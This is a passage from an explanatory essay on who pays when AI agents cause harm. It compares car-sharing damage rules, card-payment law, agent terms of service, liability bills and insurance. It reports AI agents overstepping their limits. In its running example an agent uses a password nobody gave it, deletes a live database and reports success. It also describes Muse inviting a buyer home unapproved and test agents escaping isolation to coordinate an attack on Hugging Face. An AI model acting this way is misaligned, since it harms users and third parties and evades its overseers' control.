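If a guest in Canada disagrees with the bill, the guest and host can try to settle between themselves for 20 days. After that, according to Turo's *Guest protection*, the company's claims team decides what the guest owes and charges the stored card or sends an invoice.

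Zipcar owns its cars, so it collects for damage to its own property. Its standard damage fee is up to $2,500, which members can reduce to $375 or $0 by buying more protection, according to Zipcar's *What is damage protection coverage?*. Zipcar says the fee applies even to damage from floods, hail and falling trees, but not to existing damage that a member reports before driving off. Its *Fee Policy* says that a member may sometimes owe all applicable damages and costs, even above the fee's limit. The membership contract (Zipcar, 2025) requires disputes to go to binding individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court.

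Both companies avoid arguing about fault by asking only whether the damage appeared while the customer had the car, which two sets of photographs can usually show.

### How Airbnb handles damage

Home rental is a little closer to the bookkeeper's case, because damage to a home can take longer to find. Airbnb gives a host 14 days after checkout to ask a guest to pay for damage. The guest has 24 hours to pay, offer less or refuse, and the host can then ask Airbnb to decide. If Airbnb finds the guest responsible, it can charge the guest's payment method. Airbnb also offers hosts up to $3 million of damage protection, so a host may get paid even if the guest never pays.

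Airbnb guests are responsible for damage that they, their companions or their pets cause. An Airbnb guest shouldn't have to pay if an old pipe bursts, but a Turo guest has to pay if a vandal damages the car. Airbnb's rule is fairer to the guest but requires more evidence, because a photograph of a wet floor doesn't show why the pipe burst.

### What goes wrong with these charges

A customer without photographs has little evidence to dispute a damage claim. HeraldNet's *Is she responsible for damage to her Turo even if she didn’t cause it?* (2024) printed a complaint from a woman who had rented a car in San Diego with her husband. They took no pictures because they had looked after the car, so all the evidence came from the owner. The next day Turo billed her $3,000 to replace three interior panels, for what she called minor scuffs. The bill equaled the limit on her Minimum plan, which made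 her suspicious, though that doesn't prove the charge was improper.

Fees can make a small repair expensive. Turo's processing costs can reach $150 per claim, which adds 75% to the price of a $200 repair. A Hertz contract in Iowa's public procurement records allowed Hertz to add an administrative charge, a charge for the time the car was off the road, and the car's lost resale value as Hertz itself determined it.

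Rental firms have also begun to automate the inspection. In 2025 Hertz installed scanners at some American airports to photograph each car as it leaves and returns, and software compares the images. *The Drive* reported that Hertz billed one customer $440 for a one-inch scuff on a wheel. The repair was $250, and the rest was fees of $125 for processing and $65 for administration. Hertz offered a discount for paying quickly, which gave the customer a reason not to dispute the bill.

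Hertz replied that more than 97% of the scanned cars had no billable damage, but that figure doesn't show how often the bills are wrong. Suppose 10,000 customers return cars and 200 of the cars have new damage. A scanner that finds 95% of the damaged cars and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 190 correct bills and 98 wrong ones. Hertz could truthfully say that 97% of customers received no bill, though a third of the bills were mistakes. A customer who wants to dispute a charge needs to know what share of bills are wrong, which is harder to find.

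Photographs can be false too. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported on a London academic who had rented a flat in Manhattan through Airbnb. The host claimed more than £12,000 for damage, including a cracked coffee table, and Airbnb told the guest to pay £5,314. She pointed out that the crack looked different from one picture to another, and said that someone had altered them. After the newspaper asked about the case, Airbnb dropped the claim, refunded her stay and apologised. Turo's demand for dates and locations would not stop a determined forger, because ordinary software can edit that data. Taking the picture inside the platform's app and recording its fingerprint at once, as with the entries in an interaction log, would be safer.

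The hardest problem to fix is that the company deciding a claim may gain from its own decision. Suppose a Turo guest with the Standard plan and no insurance returns a car with $5,000 of damage, and the host's plan makes the host responsible for the first $1,500 of each claim. The guest pays $500, which leaves about $3,000 for Turo. If Turo decides that the guest broke its terms, the $500 limit no longer applies and Turo can try to collect that $3,000 from the guest. Turo may well decide such cases honestly, but a guest can't easily tell whether it has.

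New York's car-sharing law gives drivers a modest safeguard by letting them or their insurers request an inspection of the car. It also gives drivers 24 hours to cancel optional protection if the trip has not begun.

### The Graves Amendment

Renting out a car risks injury to strangers as well as damage to the car. Some states, including New York, used to make a car's owner pay for the driver's negligence, so a rental company could owe millions for a customer's crash. Congress ended this for rental companies in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, and an injured person can no longer sue one merely because it owns the car.

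The company remains liable for its own negligence. For example, it can owe compensation if it rents out a car with bad brakes or hands the keys to someone who is visibly drunk. In 2010 a New York trial court held that Zipcar counts as a rental business and has the same protection.

The Graves Amendment covers only motor vehicles, so it doesn't protect a software firm. Even a similar law for AI agents would do little for the firm in the bookkeeper's case, because the client's complaint is about the firm's own choices. Such a law would also leave the injured person with only the user to sue, who may not have controlled any of the agent's actions, whereas the Graves Amendment still lets the injured person sue the driver.

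### Whether an agent's purchase is unauthorised

Card payments have a better-developed system for limiting users' losses. Under federal law, an American whose credit card is used without authority owes at most $50. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing, and up to $500 after that. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes from then on. Visa and Mastercard promise most consumers that they will pay nothing, with some conditions.

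All these limits apply only if the payment was unauthorised. A credit card payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Under the debit card rules, a payment by someone to whom the customer gave the card or login doesn't count as unauthorised, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. According to the official commentary on those rules, a customer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the customer allowed.

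An Alabama court reached the same result for credit cards in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent about $5,300. Martin said he had also asked American Express in writing to cap the account at $1,000. The court held that the $50 limit did not protect him because he had handed over the card voluntarily.

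An agent with a card resembles Martin's associate. If the bookkeeper's agent had paid $640 for a printer under a $600 limit, the bank could argue that someone with permission to use the card had merely overspent. Software is not a "person", though, so a court might instead treat the purchase as the user's own act, which would be worse for the user. In the user's favor, a signed mandate is much stronger than Martin's letter, and a bank that has received the limit has a poor excuse for accepting a payment above it. Existing law does not clearly adopt this argument, so card networks should write it into their rules.

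The user has a better case if a stranger hijacked the agent. The debit card commentary treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief got the card or login through fraud or robbery, but a web page that tricks an agent into buying something doesn't quite fit, because the thief never obtains the card. A foolish purchase within every limit is authorised, although the user can still return the goods, or dispute the charge if the goods never arrived.

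The office's own purchases are less protected, because the debit card rules cover only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes. They would not apply if the agent had paid from the employer's business account.

Regulators may yet place some of these duties on the companies that make agents. In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned technology firms to check whether their agents provide regulated services such as payments, and said that calling themselves technology providers would not exempt them, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). A British bank that refunds an unauthorised payment can recover the money from a regulated company that initiated the payment and was responsible for the problem. An agent maker in that position would have to share a cost that its terms of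 service now leave with the user and the bank.

### What the agent companies' terms provide

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the user decides what access and instructions to give a Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, and is responsible for what it does on the user's behalf. The user must set limits, supervise the agent in proportion to the risk, and monitor the accounts it can spend from. The user is also responsible for transactions and must promptly report any error to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the duties for Dots to 30 September 2026 in *GPT Builder Sole Responsibility For Content*.

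A user could be sent back and forth, because OpenAI refers the user to the bank, and the bank may reply that the user authorised the agent.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also caps the company's liability to American consumers at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees for the service, whichever is more. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if OpenAI were clearly at fault for a $2,000 purchase. The terms exclude liability for lost data. Most disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, but users can still bring an individual case in small claims court.

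Turo's cap limits what a guest has to pay for an accident, whereas OpenAI's cap limits only what OpenAI has to pay and leaves a Dots user with no limit on their own loss.

Anthropic's consumer terms from October 2025 were much the same. The liability cap was $100 or the previous six months' fees, whichever was more, and the company warned that actions its models took might not be what the user intended.

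Meta has put more emphasis on preventing bad purchases. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its Muse agent checks with the user before buying anything and keeps a record of what it has done. Link, a payment service, gives the agent a single-use card number. Link's purchase protections cover damaged or lost items and price drops, and include free returns on eligible purchases. Free returns would undo many mistaken orders, but they wouldn't help a user whose agent had accepted a binding commitment like the Davos sponsorship.

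Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that users can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse goes ahead with lower-risk actions the user has already authorised, to reduce approval fatigue.

That compromise caused trouble within weeks. Matt Robb, who lives in Toronto, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. Robb was out when the buyer arrived, and the buyer lost about 20 minutes. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb later said a standing setting for Marketplace messages had allowed this, but he had expected Muse to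 ask for approval again before any visit. If the same thing had happened with a $2,000 purchase, the company could have pointed to the setting, and Robb could have replied that permission to answer messages is not permission to invite strangers to his home. Robb's argument would be stronger, but a clause making him responsible for everything the agent does would leave little room for it.

Meta has such a clause in the terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it owns. The terms, quoted in *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*, make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. Companies whose services agents use have started to write similar clauses. Unity, which sells software for making games, treats a breach of its terms by an AI agent using a customer's account as the customer's own breach.

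### Indemnities in business contracts

Consumers do not have to indemnify OpenAI (repay it for claims that outsiders bring), but businesses that accept the same terms do, as far as the law permits. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, a business customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including what its end users do. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, such a customer can recover at most its last twelve months' fees.

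Suppose the software firm had an indemnity of this kind from the bookkeeper's employer. After paying the client its $40,000 share, the firm could recover that amount from the employer, whose total would rise from $30,000 to $70,000. The firm would then pay nothing for leaving confirmation off. Many American courts won't read an indemnity as covering the vendor's own negligence unless the wording is very clear, but a well-advised firm can draft wording that meets this standard.

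None of this reduces what the client can collect. Such contracts also "do not bind consumers or regulators," according to Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

### Limits from unfair-terms law

British law gives consumers more protection against such clauses than American law does. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. If a term has two possible meanings, the one more favourable to the consumer applies. A user could therefore argue that a clause about transactions made "on your behalf" does not cover a purchase over their stated limit. The Act also requires a company to repair or pay for damage that its digital content does to a consumer's device or files, if reasonable care would have prevented it. A term that excludes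 this duty has to pass the fairness test. A consumer whose agent deleted their family photographs would probably have a decent claim for more than $100.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) applied these rules to Muse when Meta launched it in Britain on 24 November 2026. It warned that terms should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong and must match the company's marketing. Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer after the CMA raised the issue, though the CMA did not describe the changes. A company that advertises an agent as able to work while the user sleeps would have some trouble defending a term that requires the user to watch it.

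The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law through an AI agent, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed it.

In the United States, a consumer usually has to persuade a court or arbitrator that a term is unconscionable, which generally requires both an unfair process and a harsh result. OpenAI uses separate terms for Britain and most of Europe, so the $100 figure does not apply there. The bookkeeper's employer would get little help in either place, because courts expect businesses to read their contracts. In Britain, though, a clause in a company's standard terms that excludes liability for negligence must still be reasonable.

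### Where the comparison with cars fails

Charging the user regardless of fault is tolerable for a rented car because the customer alone decides where to park it and how fast to drive. The bookkeeper only set the agent's goal, and so seems closer to a taxi passenger, who may owe a cleaning fee for being sick on the seat but doesn't pay when the driver hits a wall. The company that bills the user for harm an AI agent causes may also have built the agent.

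Before-and-after records are also much less useful for agents than for cars. A list of the client's databases at 14:00 and another at 14:05 would prove that "client-live" had disappeared, just as two photographs prove a dent. A car-sharing company can charge on that evidence alone because its customers have agreed to pay for any dent. If the software firm did the same, the employer would pay for a default setting that the firm chose.

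The bill for damaging a car is roughly limited, since a total loss costs the car's value plus some fees. There is no similar limit on the loss from a deleted database, and the victim may be a third party, so a limit in the employer's contract would not bind them. Turo handles harm to third parties separately, through liability insurance up to each state's minimum.

Still, car sharing has good features that agent companies lack. The customer learns the maximum bill before the trip, both sides record the car's condition, and the bill lists damage and fees separately. A modest charge also gives users a reason to be careful with access, which they control best. But the charge should depend on something the user did, and someone other than the agent company should make the final decision on it.

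### A charging procedure for the bookkeeper's case

The software firm could put the following procedure in its contract with the employer. The limit of $5,000 and the deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Before the task.** The screen on which the employer grants permission to delete files also shows the most it could owe for one incident, $5,000. The firm promises to pay the rest of the employer's share, even if an outsider sues the employer directly. The firm's software lists the files and databases the agent can reach, and an outside service timestamps the list and the log.
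2. **Report.** The employer or the client reports the loss within 30 days of discovering it. Turo's 24 hours would be far too short, because the agent told the bookkeeper that the task had gone well.
3. **Notice.** Within 14 days the firm sends the employer the log, the settings, an itemised estimate of the loss and the particular act it blames on the user. "You are responsible for your agent" does not count as an act.
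4. **Reply.** The employer has 21 days to answer and can ask for the database host's records. The firm takes no deposit and leaves the stored card alone.
5. **Appeal.** An outside adjudicator, whom the firm pays but does not choose, decides any dispute and can take the firm's own fault into account. The decision binds the firm if the employer accepts it. Otherwise the employer can still go to court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already works in much this way for complaints against banks.

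In this case the firm would point to the password in "setup-notes". It could remove the $5,000 limit only by proving that someone at the office had deliberately approved the deletion after the agent clearly described it. A vague instruction or a general breach of the terms would not be enough.

If the adjudicator agreed with the jury's percentages, the loss would fall like this.

| Party | Under the jury's shares | With the $5,000 limit |
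|---|---|---|
| The client | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The user (the employer pays) | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| The deployer (the software firm) | $40,000 | $65,000 |
| The developer (the model company) | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Suppose instead that the file's version history showed one of the client's own engineers had saved the password there. The employer would then have done nothing chargeable beyond giving an ordinary instruction, so the firm's charge should be zero or close to it.

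The limit costs the firm $25,000 here, but if one deletion task in 20,000 goes this badly, the average is only $1.25 per task. The block on unassigned passwords costs about 7 cents per task in the earlier figures and would prevent nine-tenths of these losses, bringing that average down to about 13 cents. The firm could charge customers for the limit, as Turo does, or insure against the larger claims.

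Having somebody else pay the losses above $5,000 would probably make customers only slightly more careless, because that is still a painful bill for a small office. For a consumer the limit should be much lower, perhaps the $50 that applies to a stolen credit card. A full appeal would cost more than that, so it would be more sensible for the company to refund such small sums without arguing about fault.

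## Proposals to place the loss on developers or insurers

Some lawmakers and scholars would avoid arguing about fault for much larger losses too. They would choose one party in advance, usually the developer or an insurer, to compensate the injured party without waiting for a jury to compare everyone's mistakes.

### Who can prevent a loss and who can spread it

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, and courts don't have to work out which precautions those are.

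In the bookkeeper's case, this reasoning would place most of the loss on the software firm. By the earlier figures, a block on unassigned passwords would cost about 7 cents per task and save $4.50. The bookkeeper's employer could have searched its shared folders for passwords, but every other office using the agent would have to do the same, and each would first have to learn that agents use passwords they find. The client is a better candidate than the employer for bearing part of the loss. A separate backup might cost $120 a year and would have saved $80,000. It would also protect against fire and theft.

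In other cases, the user can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the office has two suppliers with similar names, and the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay $8,000 to the wrong one. The bookkeeper could have checked the name in ten seconds, which costs about 11 cents at $40 an hour. The software firm doesn't know which supplier delivered the goods, so it could only interrupt every payment with a question. In still other cases, the model company may be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. If every agent built on one model tends to use stray passwords, retraining that model once could cost less than adding a block to hundreds of products.

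A second argument is that the loss should fall on whoever can best bear it. A $100,000 bill could put a small client out of business, but a firm that sells 20,000 deletion tasks can recover the same sum by adding $5 to the price of each. Insurers spread losses in much the same way. The two arguments conflict in the wrong-supplier case, where the bookkeeper is better placed to prevent the loss but the firm can spread it more easily. The $5,000 limit in the charging procedure was one compromise between them.

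### Strict and vicarious liability

Strict liability doesn't necessarily make a company more careful than negligence does, because a firm that would lose a negligence case for leaving out a cheap block already has good reason to add it. The two rules differ in who bears the losses that remain. With the block, the average loss in the bookkeeper's case falls from $5 per task to 50 cents. Under negligence, clients bear that 50 cents because the firm has taken reasonable care, while under strict liability the firm pays it and raises its price. A customer who gains only 30 cents from giving the task to an agent will then go back to doing it by hand, which is the right result because using the agent cost other people more than the customer gained. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes the general point that activities which impose costs on outsiders tend to be overproduced.

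Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to outsiders. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove fault. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, calls that proof an impossible burden when design and safety choices are known only inside a few laboratories. This claim is overstated for the bookkeeper's client but fair for someone who has to show how a developer trained a model.

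Product liability is a narrow form of strict liability, because the injured party must still prove a defect. The broad form, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, requires proof only that the activity caused the harm. The *Restatement* limits it to activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and are not in common use. A bookkeeping agent would probably meet neither condition, so a legislature would have to extend the rule to cover it.

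Under vicarious liability, a court would ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done the same thing. A human assistant who took a password from an unrelated file and deleted a live database would have been careless, so the company standing in the employer's place would pay, however well it had built the agent. If the client had mislabelled its live database "test", so that a careful assistant would have deleted it too, the company would not have to pay under vicarious liability, though it still would under the broad form of strict liability.

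The drawback of vicarious liability is that it is unclear who counts as the employer. The bookkeeper's office gave the instruction and the software firm built the controls, so either could be treated as the employer. A legislature that wanted to protect users would have to specify that the software firm is the employer.

### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who suffers injury or property damage, including the person in the driving seat. They don't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident.

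Suppose such a car hits a cyclist who was riding without lights and loses £50,000.

1. The cyclist shows that the car was driving itself and caused the accident.
2. The insurer can reduce the payment for the cyclist's own carelessness. If that was 20% of the fault, the insurer pays £40,000.
3. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer of a faulty sensor.

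The third step still requires somebody to work out who was at fault, but by then the cyclist already has the compensation, and the companies arguing about the sensor can afford engineers to investigate it.

The Act also limits cover for careless users. The person in charge of the car gets nothing for their own injuries if the accident happened solely because they negligently let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A policy can refuse cover to someone who altered the software against the policy's terms, or who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay third parties in these cases, though it can recover the money from the person who altered or neglected the software. This is stricter on users than it sounds, because an ordinary motorist may ignore an update for months.

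The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same compensation rule to cars that pass its authorisation test. The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and it protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is almost no evidence yet of how insurers will behave under it.

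Such a scheme would be harder to apply to agents. Britain already required every driver to have insurance, so Parliament only had to widen existing policies. Cars have number plates, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, pays victims when a driver is uninsured or cannot be traced. Agents have no compulsory policy and no equivalent fund. The Act covers injury and property damage, the latter up to £1.2 million, so a scheme that copied its wording might exclude deleted data.

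### The White House and the limits of current law

The Trump administration also wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, but under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

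Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His argument is strongest for criminal law, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent. It is weaker for the bookkeeper's client, since negligence needs no intent and AB 316 already bars the defense that the agent acted autonomously. It still applies to civil cases where an agent caused a loss even though every company took reasonable care, and nobody can prove a defect. Relying on lawsuits instead of new statutes leaves that gap open.

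It also leaves courts, which have few precedents, to divide responsibility between users and developers. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Bloomberg that it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month. Because OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer, there was no customer to share the fault, and the dispute is about whether OpenAI owes anything.

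### Four American proposals

Four proposals, none of them yet law, would change who pays. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. The AI Agent Accountability Act is from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures.

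| Proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | Is reasonable care a defense? | What happens to a careless user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, severe distress | Yes for careless design or poor warnings. No for a dangerously defective product or a broken promise about it. | Usually not liable under the bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking damage | In effect, yes for developers | Liable only if reckless |
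| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm their agents cause | No | Press reports mention no special rule |
| ARCH Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm only | No | Not liable under the bill, but still liable under other law |

The AI LEAD Act comes closest to covering the bookkeeper's case. It treats AI systems as products and counts financial loss as harm, which would remove two of the client's main obstacles. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a tendency to use stray passwords was not part of the design. The bill would let claimants sue on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Bexis (2025), a critic of the bill, notes that it includes no separate claim for manufacturing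 defects.

The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a "deployer", which includes both the bookkeeper's employer and businesses that run agents for others. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the federal lawsuit on request if the developer is a party and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. The bill also bars contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so caps like OpenAI's $100 might not be enforceable.

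Parts of the AI LEAD Act need redrafting. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, has a section on harm to "business or consumer", but the bill gives the private right to sue to individuals and classes of individuals. It defines a "person" as an individual or a company, which suggests that "individual" does not include companies. A company that lost its database might therefore have to wait for an attorney general to act. The bill also makes a developer and deployer who are both at fault "jointly and severally liable" for the portion each one caused, which sounds more like several liability. It has no rule for reducing the award when the claimant was careless. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025.

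The AI Agent Accountability Act is much narrower. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Users would be liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bookkeeper's agent entered a database with a password nobody had given it, which might count as hacking. But an instruction to clear out old test records was nowhere near reckless, so the software firm would be the more likely defendant.

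Reports conflict on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that it had been. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

The CLAIM Act draft would go further. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft could help the bookkeeper's client a good deal, since the client is a third party. That would depend largely on whether it covers lost data and whether the software firm counts as a developer along with the model company.

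The ARCH Act covers only developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in a training run, and only for catastrophic harm. The thresholds include a hundred deaths, five hundred serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and property damage above $1 billion within twelve months. The client's $100,000 loss is a ten-thousandth of the property damage threshold. However, the bill adds up damage over the year, so slightly more than 10,000 identical deletions might pass the threshold if a court accepted that the data was property. At one accident per 20,000 tasks, that would take about 200 million deletion tasks, which a popular model could conceivably reach.

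All frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, and could then seek contribution from one another according to how much of the harm each caused. Users, deployers and universities would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them reimburse it. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats frontier developers as manufacturers and allows courts to hold deployers jointly liable, so courts would decide more of how liability is divided.

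Other bills would shift the loss away from developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The RISE Act, whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, would give qualifying developers immunity for errors when professionals use their products for clients, also with an exception for recklessness. This immunity makes some sense when a lawyer can check a citation, but less when the professional had no realistic way to detect the error.

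*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were also negotiating a federal duty of care for AI companies that would override state AI laws. The override's wording could matter as much as the duty, because the client's negligence and product claims come from state law.

### Objections and replies

Some critics worry that users will become careless if developers pay for everything. An office might leave passwords anywhere and tell its agent to finish the job "whatever it takes". The AI LEAD Act is vulnerable to this objection because a reckless instruction isn't obviously an intentional misuse. Users would still have reasons to be careful, since they could lose their own data and clients, and a negligence claim against them under state law would probably survive. The British scheme answers the objection better because it lets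 whoever paid the victim recover from others at fault. The parties then argue about fault, which strict liability was supposed to avoid, but the argument no longer delays the victim's compensation.

A developer facing unlimited liability might withdraw useful products rather than risk bankruptcy, because one fault in a popular model could cause losses in thousands of offices at once. Unlimited liability may also deter less than it seems to, since a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The average loss is $1 million a year, but the developer's own average loss is only $10,000. It would have no financial reason to buy a $200,000 precaution that removed the risk.

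Compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement, probably combined with a cap on liability, would reduce both problems. American nuclear power has worked this way since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the Act caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion. The cap keeps the industry insurable, but if damage exceeds it, victims depend on Congress for further compensation. For an office agent, a cap of a few million dollars per incident would be more than enough in nearly every case.

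Rules that make the developer pay fit open models poorly, because the developer cannot recall the models and may earn nothing from them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Under the ARCH Act, the original developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The five-year limit protects developers, but the foreseeability requirement may not, because developers can foresee that some users will remove a model's safeguards. The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm, which is little help when the original model also contributed.

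The reply is that a company that releases a model it cannot recall has chosen that risk. This is persuasive for a company with billions in revenue but much less so for a student. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, and someone who writes an agent for personal use meets its definition of a developer. The ARCH Act's computing threshold exempts the student, but it also exempts the software firm in the bookkeeper's case. For ordinary losses, it would be better to base liability on whether the software is supplied commercially, as the EU directive does when it exempts non-commercial open-source software. A business that builds a product on a free model would still be liable for the product.

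### What insurers cover and exclude

All these schemes assume that somebody will insure the risk. The general liability policies that most businesses hold would be of little use in the bookkeeper's case, because standard American wording excludes most claims for lost electronic data. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry, also issued exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add them, so two firms with similar policies may have very different cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

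The software firm would do better to claim on technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers losses to customers and others when a technology product fails. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Insurers faced the same problem with cyberattacks and gradually changed their policies to explicitly cover or exclude them. A cyber policy might pay the client's own costs of restoring the database, but such policies often require a security failure, and the insurer could argue that a login with a valid password wasn't one.

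In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling specialist AI policies with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The *Financial Times* reported that the policy would pay when an AI system performed worse than it had at first, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not help the software firm, because its agent may have been destroying one live database in every 20,000 tasks since it went on sale, in which case its performance never declined. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass.

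Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. This is a serious obstacle to compulsory insurance, since many agents run on the same few models. It also suggests that private insurers could cover isolated accidents like the bookkeeper's, while a shared pool or the government covered the rare failure that causes many losses at once.

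### Two schemes applied to the bookkeeper's case

Suppose first that the AI LEAD Act is in force and the client is self-employed, so the client clearly has the right to sue. The software firm and the model company both count as developers. The bookkeeper's employer neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it, so the court dismisses the employer from the case. The client proves that both products were defective, and the court borrows state law to deduct 10% for the missing backup. The bill doesn't specify how two developers share a loss, but if the jury's two-to-one ratio still applies, the firm pays $60,000 and the model company $30,000.

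Under a British-style scheme, the law would require the software firm to insure its agent for harm to outsiders, including lost data. The client would use line 5 of the log to show that the agent sent the deletion command without approval, and the insurer would pay $90,000. The insurer would then recover $30,000 from the employer and $20,000 from the model company, based on the same shares of fault.

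| Who bears the loss | Jury's shares | AI LEAD Act | Insurer has paid | Insurer has recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The user (the employer pays) | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| The deployer (the software firm or its insurer) | $40,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| The developer (the model company) | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

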